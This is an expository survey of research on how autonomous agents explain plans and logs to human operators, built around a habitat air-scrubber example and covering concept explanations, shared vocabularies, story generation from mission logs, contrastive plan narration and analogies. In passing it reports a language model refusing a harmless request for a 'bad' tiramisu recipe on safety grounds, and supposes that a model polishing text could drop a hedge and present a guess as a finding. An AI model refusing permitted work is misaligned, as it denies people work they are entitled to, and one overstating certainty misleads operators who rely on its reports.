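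Because the classifiers make mistakes, the full method lowers a candidate's probability with each contrary case and drops the candidate only when that probability falls below 1%. It gives a confidence level for the surviving explanation. In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge* and two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the search found the right concept every time, but its confidence was as low as 51% for one very common concept. If the cabin lights are on in nearly every simulated situation, starting A will nearly always work with the lights on, whether or not it needs them, so those successes are weak evidence that it does.

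After playing Sokoban, six graduate students supplied 25 concepts for one version of the game, and seven supplied 38 for the other. The classifiers for all the games averaged more than 99% accuracy, which would be hard to match with real sensors and worn equipment.

Other graduate students then judged the explanations. Nineteen out of 20 preferred to be told the missing precondition rather than shown only which action had failed. Sixteen out of 20 preferred the explanation of costs to a plain list of what each step cost. They rated the explanations they chose as only moderately complete, at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5. In a second experiment, students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When they broke this rule, 23 of them received the explanation in words, and 25 saw a saliency map, an image highlighting the areas that mattered most to an AI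 player. Students who received the explanation in words finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who saw the map (p = 0.021). They also needed fewer steps, 36 compared with 53.

This is good evidence that words can teach a rule faster than highlighting. The maps highlighted the switch, but a player still had to work out what to do with it. However, the students were playing the game themselves, so the experiment does not show whether such explanations help someone supervise an agent or notice when it is wrong. The method is also post hoc, meaning it constructs the reason after the agent has chosen. It can find a condition that is true in the agent's model without showing that it affected the choice. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that, because the concepts come from users, an explanation can easily confirm what a user already believed. The stated confidence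 is their safeguard against this.

### Vocabularies for ships and robot teams

The Royal Netherlands Navy expects its ships to become more complicated while their crews shrink. *IMMENS*, by Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, presents a prototype from the Dutch research organisation TNO that proposes plans to a ship's command team. The software plans with goals, tasks, constraints and resources, and the officers see the same four kinds of item on the screen. For example, the number of injured crew members affects the score for the goal "safety of personnel", and a low score prompts the software to consider a medical evacuation, or "medevac". When an officer points at "medevac", the display highlights the helicopter that would carry it out, the helicopter's position on the map, and the goal it serves.

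IMMENS also uses plays, which are named plan templates that the crew and system practise together during training. An officer can start a play by name and let the system fill in the details, or open it and change the settings. In the demonstration scenario, IMMENS proposes a play when two fighter jets are six minutes away, and the officer can simulate the play's effect on the ship's goals before accepting it. The habitat's crew could practise the backup plan for a scrubber failure as a play called "single scrubber". The agent would then need to announce only that name and which scrubber had failed.

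Three experienced navy specialists walked through one scenario with the prototype and decided together whether it delivered each claimed benefit. Human-factors researchers assessed it in a separate workshop. The specialists liked the plays and the way the screen presented tasks and resources, but they had trouble with the goals. A plan might sharply lower the score for anti-submarine warfare while slightly raising the one for safety of personnel, and they didn't know how to compare the two. They also could not tell whether the ship was meeting a constraint, what the constraint's value meant, or whether it could change. They found the highlighted links clear and informative but did not agree that the links gave insight into the system's reasoning.

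Barnhoorn and colleagues acknowledge that a highlighted link doesn't show what kind of link it is. A constraint, for example, may protect a goal or get in its way. All the specialists knew the word "constraint", but they still needed to know how this one affected the goal. They also saw limits to the plays, which may suit a response to a threat better than the continual manoeuvring of anti-submarine warfare. The plan on the screen can also diverge from the one people are following, because IMMENS has no record of spoken orders. The evaluation gives useful design advice, but it doesn't measure how quickly or accurately a crew works with the system.

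Army planners already share a vocabulary in the graphics they draw on maps. A phase line, for example, runs across the terrain and coordinates when and where units move. In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues tested part of a toolset that aims to turn such drawings directly into instructions for robots. At the US Military Academy at West Point, 22 people each moved a simulated team of four robots across a field twice in a wedge formation. At each of three phase lines, they radioed for permission to continue. In one run they placed a waypoint for every robot at every line, while in the other they placed one waypoint per line and the robots kept the formation by themselves. Every 30 seconds they answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robots could crash into each other.

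| Average result | Waypoint for each robot | One waypoint for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the situation | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Time to finish | 4.0 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Workload, out of 100 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Only the first two differences were significant, and the formation score was bound to improve because the robots were holding the formation themselves. The better answers about the situation are more interesting, but they are weak evidence about map graphics because participants had the same sketch, with the same phase lines, in both runs. The runs differed in the planning software and in how much the robots coordinated among themselves. Someone who places three waypoints instead of 12 has more attention left for questions. This was a pilot study, and Aldridge and colleagues had calculated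 that a full one would need 36 people. To find out what the graphics contribute, they would have to give two groups robots with the same abilities and have only one group use phase lines.

JSwarm is a language for people and robot swarms to communicate in, based on Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language. As Lawless, Sofge and Lofaro (2023) summarise it in *Interdisciplinary approaches to the structure and performance*, JSwarm separates what a message means from the rules for constructing it, to reduce ambiguity. Its designers demonstrated it on shepherding, a way of guiding a swarm. They had not yet run studies with people, so nobody knew whether operators would find it easy to learn or whether it would help them understand a swarm better.

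### When no existing word fits

If the agent reports that its vocabulary lacks a concept, somebody has to decide whether to describe the concept in existing words or invent a new one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words, on the premise that machines divide up the world differently from people, even where the same word seems to fit both. Researchers once found a unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit responds to whatever a person would call sentiment. An unfamiliar name would make them more likely to check what it responds to.

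The habitat agent might learn to recognise a pattern of airflow and temperature that often precedes trouble in either scrubber. If the designers label it "clogging", the crew will clean the filter, which may have nothing to do with the problem. A neutral label such as "Pattern K" avoids that mistake, but it doesn't help the crew decide what to do until they have learned what usually follows the pattern.

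Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if a long enough description in ordinary words might capture any concept, because descriptions are slow to use and hard to combine with other words. They point out that without the word "house" we could not make "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also think a good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A name for one exact combination of sensor readings would almost never apply again, while "anomaly" is too broad to be informative.

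To show that a new word can work in practice, they added some to Gemma, a language model from Google. Such a model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues gave the new word w an embedding E_w and kept the rest of the model fixed. They then trained it on pairs of responses to prompts containing w:

choose E_w to minimise the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the preferred response, y_r is the rejected one, and L is a loss that falls as the model favours y_c more over y_r. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the new word.

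Two of the words expressed human concepts to the model. One stood for keeping to a requested length. In Hewitt and colleagues' test, Gemma never met the length requirements when asked in ordinary English, but it often did when asked with the new word. The other stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more.

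A third word was meant to convey a concept from the model to people, which is what a crew would need. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the word was trained on the contrast between the highest and lowest scorers. Answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense averaged 3.8, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". When asked for the bad kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and its lowest-scored answers were often refusals. The gap in scores is modest, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4, but it shows that the model can respond to the word fairly consistently. No users took part, so the result doesn't show whether the word helps anybody understand the model. Hewitt and colleagues also say that new words do not make explanations faithful.

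Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn a machine's concepts from examples instead of new words. They worked with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity linked to particular plans. They discarded patterns that already appeared in human games and patterns that did not help another AI system learn to play the same way. They made chess puzzles from the rest. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the right-hand side of the board, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to prepare to regroup on the left.

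Four top grandmasters solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. All four then found its moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. But the study compared the four players with their own earlier scores, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The players were also exceptional learners, and according to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship title. Schut and colleagues say they relied on the players' ability to generalise from examples, and that without it, communicating such concepts may require new language. Researchers can also check whether an unfamiliar chess plan is sound far more easily than a crew can check an unfamiliar diagnosis.

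The experiment weakens the claim that people need a new word before they can learn a machine's concept, but they may still need one to talk about it afterwards. Whether a crew should learn a new name depends largely on how often the concept will come up and whether there is time to learn it. A rare fault is better described in familiar terms, such as "airflow in A is falling in bursts, cause unknown". If pattern K appears every few weeks, the crew could study examples in a simulator before the mission and then use the short name over the radio. It is too late to teach the concept or the name during an emergency.

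Familiar words need some care too, because their meanings can shift in use. *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on this with 36 people in total. In one scripted conversation, participants had to suggest a "good" activity for a friend visiting San Francisco. The agent first linked "good" to "thrilling", then mentioned that the friend loved baking and that a local bakery was offering a class. Participants revised what they meant by "good" in response to the agent's suggestions, especially when it brought in social context such as the friend's love of baking. The effect may be weaker for technical terms, because "good" is much looser than "offline" and the script was designed to make people reconsider, but terms such as "minor fault" are loose too. If the agent keeps applying "minor fault" to problems that need attention within the hour, the crew may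 gradually accept that usage, and a relief operator who missed those conversations will read the next report differently. A written definition, such as "minor fault: carbon dioxide stays below 4.0 mmHg for 24 hours without crew action", gives both operators a fixed meaning and gives the agent a rule it can test.

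## Turning a plan or a mission log into a story

By the end of a shift, the habitat agent may have logged thousands of entries in words the whole crew understands, yet an operator coming on duty could read them all without finding out why scrubber A is off. To turn the log into a story, the agent has to divide it into events, link them by cause and motive, choose an order and a level of detail, and put the result into words or pictures. The same steps work for a plan, except that its events haven't happened yet.

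### The scrubber case as a log and as a story

The agent's log for the scrubber case might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:12:00 | Cabin lights: day setting |
| 09:12:04 | Scrubber A: output below expected range |
| 09:12:31 | Valve in A: stuck, probability 0.67 |
| 09:12:33 | Plan rejected: A on, B high; needs 1,300 W, 1,000 W free |
| 09:12:34 | Plan rejected: A off, B high, exercise kept; peak 4.3 mmHg, limit 4.0 |
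| 09:12:35 | Plan chosen: A off 6 h, B high, two exercise sessions postponed; peak 3.4 mmHg |
| 09:12:36 | Scrubber A: shutdown commanded |
| 09:12:41 | Scrubber A: fan current zero, shutdown confirmed |
| 09:12:43 | Scrubber B: high, drawing 900 W |
| 09:12:50 | Schedule: 10:00 and 13:30 exercise moved to evening |

An event is a piece of the log that a person would think of as one happening. The shutdown command and the confirmation five seconds later count as one event, "A shut down", unless the confirmation doesn't arrive. The entry about the lights is left out because nothing else in the log depends on it.

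The agent then links the remaining events. Some links are causes, as when the fall in A's output led to the diagnosis. Others are motives, as when the agent moved the exercise sessions to keep the air within its limit. The agent should take both from its record of what depended on what, because closeness in time is weak evidence of a link. For example, the lights changed four seconds before A's output fell, so a program that linked neighbouring entries would wrongly identify the change in lighting as the cause.

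With the links in place, the agent can tell the story in about half a minute:

> Scrubber A's output dropped at 09:12, probably because a valve has stuck, so I shut A down until 15:12 and set B to high. B on high leaves too little power to run A as well. B alone can keep carbon dioxide below its limit of 4.0 mmHg only if nobody exercises, so I moved the 10:00 and 13:30 exercise sessions to this evening. Carbon dioxide should peak at 3.4 mmHg.

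"Probably" applies only to the claim about the valve. The drop in A's output and the agent's shutdown of A are known events, so those statements need no hedge, while "should" marks the peak as a projection. A language model that polishes the wording could easily drop "probably" and present the guess about the valve as a finding.

### How Glaykos builds a story from vehicle logs

Glaykos, a system that debriefs people on missions by teams of autonomous underwater vehicles, carries out all of these steps. *The Design and Implementation of a System for the Automatic Generation* (Johnson, 2011) describes how it turns the vehicles' logs into a three-dimensional replay of the mission, narrated by a computer voice with subtitles. Johnson built it at Heriot-Watt University, which later developed the MIRIAM chat interface.

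The vehicles follow a planner, and their logs contain beliefs (what a vehicle takes to be true), desires (its goals) and intentions (the actions in its plan). Glaykos loads every entry into one large network. It then adds connections between the entries, such as what had to be true before an action could start, the action's expected effects, and the goal it served.

It builds two smaller graphs from this network, one linking actions to goals and the other linking events to the events they led to. For example, when a camera detects a mine, the detection leads to a new goal of destroying it, which leads to a new plan that sends out another vehicle. Because the links come from the planner's own record, the story is more likely to be faithful than MIRIAM's answers, whose reasons came from a human expert. The method would not work on the log of a learned policy, because that log contains no goals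 or intentions.

The graphs leave the order of telling open. When several vehicles work at once, many different orders put every cause before its effect. Johnson drew on psychological research which found that readers slow down when a text jumps to a new place, time, character, motive or chain of causes. Glaykos therefore gives each event n a distance from the story so far:

distance(n) = S(n) + T(n) + P(n) + M(n) + C(n)

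| Term | What increases the distance |
|---|---|
| S, space | Distance between this event and the last one that had a location |
| T, time | Time between this event and the previous one, with an extra penalty for going backwards |
| P, protagonist | A change of vehicle, with separate penalties for a new vehicle and one the listener has already met |
| M, motivation | A change of goal, or a jump between steps that serve the same goal |
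| C, causation | The number of events told since this event's cause, or a fixed penalty if the cause has not come up yet |

Glaykos adds up the distances between events and searches for the order with the lowest total. This is a version of the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Here the events are the cities, but the distance to the next event depends on all the events told so far, because it is short only if the listener has already heard that event's cause.

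The penalties a designer sets determine how readily the story jumps back in time. Suppose the habitat agent deals with a scrubber at minutes 0, 2 and 4 and with a water pump at minutes 1 and 3. Each minute moved in either direction adds one point, going backwards adds five more, and each change of goal adds ten. The lowest total decides the order. Time order gets 4 points for the minutes and 40 for four changes of goal, or 44 in total. Telling the scrubber events first and then going back to the pump gets 14 points for time and 10 for one change of goal, or 24. If a change of goal added only two points, time order would have the lower total, 12 against 16.

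Johnson tried two ways of searching for the best order. One builds stories event by event and discards any that put an effect before its cause or already score worse than the best complete story. It found the best order for two simple missions almost instantly. The other, a genetic algorithm, starts with a set of candidate orders, including chronological order, and repeatedly combines the best ones. It took about ten seconds on the simple missions. On a more complex mission, the genetic algorithm settled on a good order in almost two minutes. The event-by-event search had found only a much worse one after running two and a half times as long. Two minutes is acceptable for a debriefing but too slow for explaining an alarm.

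Glaykos also supplies background, such as what a vehicle's scanner does. It tracks what the listener has heard and repeats a fact that hasn't come up recently, up to a set number of times. This crude model of memory treats every listener alike. Finally, the program puts each event into a sentence and announces jumps in time, as in "Skipping backward by 24 seconds".

### Faults in the generated stories

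Johnson generated debriefs for three simulated missions. In the maintenance mission, vehicles lifted and inspected three seabed installations, repaired one, and carried another back to base. In the mine mission, vehicles searched an area, inspected three objects, and destroyed the two that were mines. The third mission combined the other two, with both teams working at once. Johnson then listed 18 places in the debriefs that might confuse a listener.

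Half of these came from the ordering. The worst was in the combined mission. The listener hears that a vehicle has finished examining an object and that the team has now classified every object. Fourteen statements about other matters follow before the debrief reports that the vehicle's camera had found a mine. Until then, a listener could reasonably assume that the object was harmless. Glaykos tells each event only once, and it placed the discovery at the start of the next chain of events, the destruction of the mine. Johnson proposes mentioning the discovery when it happens, saying that the story will return to it, and repeating it later, but an ordering method that visits each event once cannot do this.

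Other faults came from the planner. After a vehicle blows up a mine, the debrief reports that it "put its bomb in passive mode". The planner needed every action to finish before it could count a goal as met, so the log included an ending for this action too. Glaykos rendered the log correctly, but the log itself was unrealistic, since a real vehicle would be unlikely to report anything after setting off its bomb. In the maintenance mission, the listener hears, without explanation, that a vehicle puts an installation down and immediately picks it up again. This happened because the planner treated lifting something to inspect it and lifting something to move it as separate actions.

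One fault was only in the wording. The program used "it" for the inspection vehicle right after a sentence that ended with the manipulator vehicle, so a listener could easily attribute the next two actions to the wrong vehicle.

Johnson checked whether people paused longer than usual at these places. Some did at the ambiguous "it" and at the installation that the vehicle put down and picked up. Only one person paused noticeably longer at a late discovery, and did so only once. Johnson concludes that the ordering faults matter less than the others. However, people pause when they notice something odd, so a listener who wrongly believes that an object is harmless would have no reason to pause.

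### What people remembered

Johnson tested the debriefs in three experiments. In the first, 12 people each saw the maintenance mission and the mine mission, one as a Glaykos story and the other in strict time order with the same computer voice. In the second, six people saw one mission as a Glaykos story and explored the other in a replay they controlled, which imitated SeeByte's existing tool, SeeTrack. In the third, five experts on underwater vehicles saw only the combined mission, either as a story or in the replay.

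After each mission, participants watched a short animated film to prevent them from relying on short-term memory, then wrote down what had happened in the mission. Their accuracy score went up for events they reported correctly and down for events that had not taken place. Average accuracy was higher for the Glaykos story in every comparison, though only slightly in the mine and combined missions. The table gives the p-values for these differences, with values below 0.05 counted as significant.

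| Mission | Story against time order | Story against self-controlled replay |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Mines | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Combined | Not compared | 0.94 |
| All missions | 0.12 | 0.080 |
| All missions, without participant 13 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Participant 13 described a vehicle that was not in the mission. Johnson learned only after the session that this person had come straight from a long-haul flight. He treats the participant as an outlier and concludes that the story improved accuracy. With participant 13 included, only the maintenance mission supports that conclusion. The exclusion is understandable, but crews on long missions get tired too, and an explanation that helps only rested people is less useful to them.

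The experiments also can't separate the effect of reordering events from the effects of the other changes. The Glaykos version included charts showing which goal each action served, and the time-order version did not. More than half of the participants praised the charts in their written comments and nobody criticised them, while the reordering drew more complaints than praise. So the charts may explain much of the better recall. Johnson recommends testing a version that keeps the charts but tells events in time order, with at least ten people in each group.

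Nine people controlled their own replay, and all but two of them went back over more of the mission than Glaykos did (p = 0.032). They had to search for the important moments, while Glaykos already had their locations. Yet they finished in about 70% of the time the Glaykos debrief took. Johnson attributes this partly to the computer voice, which was slower than reading the subtitles. Everyone who commented on the voice disliked it. An operator who is short of time will care more about how long the debrief takes than about how often it goes back.

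People also paused for longer between events in the Glaykos version than in the time-order one (p = 0.004), although Johnson had predicted the opposite. They may have been reading the charts, which stayed on the screen during the pauses. Slightly more people preferred the Glaykos version in the first experiment, and preferences split evenly in the second. Some participants disliked having no control over the story, but in the second experiment, most of those who preferred the self-controlled replay still felt that the Glaykos version had left them better informed.

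### Causal order and time order

The participants' own accounts suggest how people organise a mission in memory. Eighteen people in Johnson's first two experiments wrote 36 accounts. Only eight accounts kept to time order, while 14 followed chains of cause and effect and 14 grouped events by goal. Four of the five experts also grouped the combined mission by goal. People who had heard a mission in time order still tended to retell it by cause or goal, and those who had explored it themselves were the least likely to retell it by cause.

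Listeners seem to regroup events by cause or goal whatever order they hear them in, and a causal story does some of that regrouping for them. It makes it easier to recall why something happened, while time order makes it easier to recall when. In the first experiment, participants rated seven aspects of each version, and the only clear difference was that they found the order of events easier to follow in the time-order version (p = 0.001).

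Listing events in time order can hide the reasons for them. If 30 unrelated entries separate the stuck valve from the change to the exercise schedule, the operator may never connect the two and may restore the sessions because she sees no reason for the change.

Telling a story in causal order can hide that two things happened at once. Suppose the habitat agent starts a water recycler at 11:00 that draws 90 W. A causal story follows the scrubbers until 15:12, then goes back to 11:00 for the recycler. Each part sounds harmless, but together they mean that the habitat had only 10 W to spare for over four hours. In time order, the recycler starts while B is still on high, so the operator is more likely to add up the load.

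Causal order can also blur what the agent knew at the time. Suppose an astronaut opens A at 14:00 and finds that the valve is fine and a sensor has failed. "The sensor failed, so I shut A down" gives the true cause but misreports the agent's reason, because at 09:12 the agent thought the valve had probably stuck. Anyone investigating the decision needs to know what the agent believed then, and when that changed. People also find the causal version easier to believe because it is a neater story.

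Johnson thinks the best order depends on the listener and the mission. Eight of the 18 people who described two missions used a different order for each. One participant found the jumps in time confusing but thought they might be less of a problem with more vehicles, when simultaneous action would be too busy to follow. For a debriefing on a mission with several strands, it seems reasonable to group events by cause or goal, give clock times, and repeat any discovery that starts a new strand. While a fault is still developing, time order is safer, because the operator has to know the state of everything at once.

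### Choosing the level of detail

The half-minute story of the scrubbers would suit an operator starting her shift. A colleague passing the screen needs one line, and the engineer who will repair A needs the sensor readings. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso describe a way to produce all of these from one record in *Verbalization* (2016), which deals with mobile robots that travel through buildings and then describe their routes. They give the robot three settings:

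- Abstraction is the kind of vocabulary. The robot can describe its route in map coordinates or in terms of corridors and rooms.
- Locality is the part of the route to cover, such as the whole journey, one floor, or the area around one room.
- Specificity is the amount of detail, from a one-line summary to a full narrative.

An operator may want to change abstraction without changing specificity, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, "A's fan current is zero" is short but technical, while a step-by-step account of how the agent protected the air supply could be long and contain no technical terms. In the scrubber case, locality would determine whether the story covers only A, both scrubbers, or everything that drew power that morning.

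The settings also limit what an operator can find out. If she sets locality to scrubber A, the story will leave out the recycler, even though the recycler has used up most of the spare power. The agent may therefore have to override a setting when it excludes something that affects her decision, which the agent can find by following the links between events.

### Timelines, maps and panels

A screen can show several views of a story side by side. Nakano and Goodrich, in *Graphical Narrative Interfaces*, consider astronauts in orbit who supervise a rover on the planet while doing other work. If the rover's camera fails for a minute and recovers, they may miss the alarm. Somebody then finds the failure in the log at the debriefing and has to work out why it happened and what the camera missed. Designers of ordinary displays assume that people see information when it arrives. Nakano and Goodrich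 wanted a display that could summarise the mission whenever an astronaut looked at it.

Their prototype treats each of the rover's tasks as an event and compares what the rover did with what the plan required, such as reaching a place by a certain time. It shows the results on a timeline, on a map and in a box of text, each of which can give more or less detail. Selecting an event in one view highlights it in the others, and right-clicking brings up more information. A fourth panel filters the events. A mission manager can check how many waypoints the rover reached and where it lost time, while a scientist can look only at the experiments.

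Nakano and Goodrich use the race between the tortoise and the hare to show why point of view matters. The tortoise won because it kept going, and the hare lost because it slept. Both explanations are true, but they give different causes. Similarly, the habitat crew missed two exercise sessions because a valve probably stuck and because the power supply could not run both scrubbers. A technician who hears only about the valve will repair it, and a designer who hears only about the power may ask for a larger supply. An agent that always tells the story from one side will keep steering people towards the same remedy.

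Linked views could also ease the choice between causal and time order, because the text can follow causes while the timeline shows that the recycler ran at the same time as B. But Nakano and Goodrich did not test the design with users, so we don't know whether it would help astronauts understand the mission better. They measured only how fast it ran. The part of the program that writes the summaries took 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.12 for the equivalent part of the interface they had adapted, which is fast enough to use during a mission.

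A comic graph is a more compact way to show a sequence of changes. It draws the parts of a system and the links between them as a graph, then repeats the graph in a row of captioned panels, changing only what is different each time. For the scrubber case, every panel could show A, B, the power supply, the air and the exercise schedule in the same positions:

1. Both scrubbers are running normally.
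2. A has a dashed outline and a question mark, with the caption "Valve probably stuck".
3. A is grey, B is on high, and the power supply has 100 W left.
4. The exercise sessions have moved to the evening, and the projected peak is 3.4 mmHg.

Nothing moves around between panels, so the reader can spot each change quickly and look back at an earlier panel without rewinding. The crew must learn what the dashed outline means, since a picture has no ready equivalent of "probably". The format also becomes crowded when many things change at once, and a row of panels can suggest that each one caused the next. The goal charts in Glaykos, which participants liked, are similar, but they change as the replay runs instead of staying visible in a row.

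### Comparing two plans

When an operator asks why the agent chose one plan over another, the agent needs to explain how the two differ, so a story about one plan is not enough. If the agent described both plans in full, the operator would have to find the differences herself. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm called ACXON that reports only the differences.

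In their example, somebody asks a robot for a drink, and the robot can bring either tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge. It stores what it knows about each plan as short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "bringing tea, has cost, 27". It then uses simple rules to compare the plans on cost, expected duration and number of tasks. The tea plan has six tasks, costs 27 and takes 27 seconds, while the cola plan has eight tasks, costs 59 and takes 59 seconds. The tea plan is lower on all three, so the robot concludes that it is better.

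ACXON builds the narrative in four steps:

1. It finds the two plans in the robot's memory.
2. It collects facts about them at one of three levels of detail. The first level covers only direct comparisons, such as "is cheaper than". The second adds each plan's tasks and properties, and the third adds facts about those, such as the actual cost.
3. It removes every fact that the plans share, along with the details attached to that fact.
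4. It groups the remaining facts into sentences, using "while" to mark a contrast.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested ACXON on 30 pairs of plans from three sets of standard planning problems, including one about rovers and one about scheduling a space crew. They compared its narratives with those from an earlier algorithm that describes each plan separately. They estimated listening and reading times from word counts, assuming 160 words a minute for speech and 400 for silent reading.

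| Level of detail | Listening, separate accounts | Listening, ACXON | Reading, separate accounts | Reading, ACXON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 9 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| 2 | 171 s | 101 s | 68 s | 40 s |
| 3 | 783 s | 259 s | 313 s | 104 s |

At the first level, ACXON's explanation takes longer because it includes how the plans compare, whereas the earlier algorithm's includes only the fact that both are plans. At the third level, ACXON cuts the listening time by two thirds, but the explanation still lasts more than four minutes. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues accept that this is too long for a conversation, and suggest that the robot start with the shortest version and add detail on request. They also describe a way to restrict the comparison to chosen features. In the drinks example, leaving out the lists of tasks reduces the number of facts from 15 to seven.

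No users took part, so the times are only estimates, and nobody knows whether the narratives help people choose between plans. The ACXON texts at the first two levels suit an average college student, according to a standard readability formula. At the third level, the separate accounts scored as far easier to read because their sentences are shorter. The wording is still close to the stored facts, as in "is better plan than and is cheaper plan than".

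Under the rule for choosing the better plan, one plan has to win on every measure. Suppose the habitat agent could get A running again in three hours with an astronaut's help or in six hours without it. The first plan is faster and the second takes less of the crew's time, so neither wins overall. An agent that reports "no overall winner" and lists the differences leaves the trade-off to the crew, which may be what they want. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues allow designers to use other rules, such as giving more weight to cost, but then the narrative should mention the weights, since they may have determined the result.

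Listing the differences between plans also doesn't explain them. The cola plan costs more because the fridge is farther away, but the sample narrative gives the two costs without mentioning the distance. For the scrubbers, "peak 3.4 against peak 4.3" leaves out that people breathe out more carbon dioxide when they exercise. If the agent has causal links, it can use them to add the reason.

Removing shared facts shortens the comparison, but it can also remove the fact that matters most. If both plans run B on high for hours, ACXON omits this. An operator who knows that B has been overheating would need that fact to see that she should reject both plans and look for a third.

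## Choosing an analogy and stating where it fails

An operator learns from the story in the scrubber case that A is off because a valve has probably stuck. If she has never studied the machine, she may still wonder why one stuck valve stops it from cleaning the air. The agent could explain the engineering, or it could say that A's bed, the material that traps carbon dioxide, is "a sponge that must be wrung out". The analogy takes a few seconds to say, but parts of it are false, and she doesn't know which parts.

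### What an analogy carries

When people hear that a battery is like a reservoir, they don't conclude that the battery is full of water. They conclude that it stores energy and releases it to power other things. The theory of structure mapping, from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), explains this with a distinction between attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow", and a relation links two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". To interpret an analogy, people match each object b in the source with an object t in the target, then apply three rules:

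- Drop the attributes: A(b₁) does not carry over.
- Try to keep the relations: R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- Prefer relations that a higher-order relation ties together: R′(R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₂, b₃)) becomes R′(R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₂, t₃)).

R′ is a relation between relations, such as "causes". Gentner calls the third rule the systematicity principle and illustrates it with the comparison between an atom and the solar system. The sun is more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. This is because mass belongs to a system that also includes distance, attraction and orbits, where changing one changes the others, and temperature is not part of that system.

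In the sponge analogy, the sponge stands for the bed and the water stands for the carbon dioxide. The sponge's softness is an attribute, so it isn't part of the comparison. The comparison keeps the causal chain, in which a full sponge soaks up no more until somebody empties it.

Gentner cites studies in which people wrote down what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them. They wrote mostly about relations, and they rated comparisons as more apt when they found more relations to describe. But an apt analogy can still be false. Squeezing a sponge forces the water out at once, so the sponge is immediately ready to use again. Because this is also a causal chain, the same rules carry it over to the bed, where it is false.

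The rules cover only how the relations fit together, and people have to judge separately whether the result is true. In a later overview, *Analogy* (2025), Gentner says the matches should be consistent, and the inferences should not contradict what is known about the target and should be relevant to the goal, if there is one. An operator who needs the analogy because she doesn't know how the bed works is unlikely to spot a contradiction, so the agent or its designers have to check for her. A program could help list the inferences to check, since Gentner and Forbus (2025) describe a computer model of structure mapping that aligns the relations in two cases.

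### Why the agent should point out the connection

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. The doctor cannot operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The best solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

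Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads to it will go off under a large force but not a small group, so he splits his army and sends a small group down every road at the same time. Other students read a version in which he splits the army to put on an impressive parade, a reason that has no counterpart in the puzzle.

| What the students had | Found the solution, at least in part |
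|---|---|
| Fortress story to look at, told it might help | 76% of 47 |
| Parade story to look at, told it might help | 49% of 45 |
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story memorised with two others, told one might help | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story memorised with two others, told nothing | 20% of 15 |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, but those who got no hint mostly failed to connect it with the puzzle. The 20% figure overstates their success, because two of the three students it counts had only part of the solution and said they hadn't considered using the stories. When the fortress story was the only one students had to memorise, 41% found the solution without a hint and another 35% found it after one.

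Later work supports this pattern. Pedone (2001) reports that about 10% of people typically solve the problem with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% once they get the hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that the hint helped significantly. A crew that heard about the sponge in a briefing may therefore not think of it when A fails, so the agent should name it again and say what it matches.

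Gick and Holyoak also found that people given a good analogy think of fewer other ideas. Students who read the fortress story suggested 1.17 other solutions on average, compared with 2.12 for those who read no story. In the group without a story, 28% thought of shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2% of the fortress group did.

A poor analogy can also lead people to break the rules of the problem. In an earlier experiment, ten students read that the general dug a tunnel under the mines. The puzzle ruled out surgery, but eight of them suggested operating or pushing a tube through the stomach wall, compared with 43% of the other 30 students. Four of the eight did so only after the experimenter reminded them to use the story, and some thought the ban on operating was ambiguous.

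These were students solving one puzzle, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a trained crew would miss a connection or fix on a bad one. But the crowding-out effect is a reason to be cautious with analogies while the cause of a fault is uncertain. An agent that says "sponge" when A's output first drops may steer the crew towards a full bed and away from a failed sensor.

### Working through the sponge

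An agent's designers can prepare an analogy in five steps:

1. Name the relation that the crew has to grasp.
2. Pick a source that everybody on the crew knows.
3. List what matches.
4. List the false inferences that the source invites, and what somebody might do if she believed them.
5. Put the most dangerous one into the explanation, next to the analogy.

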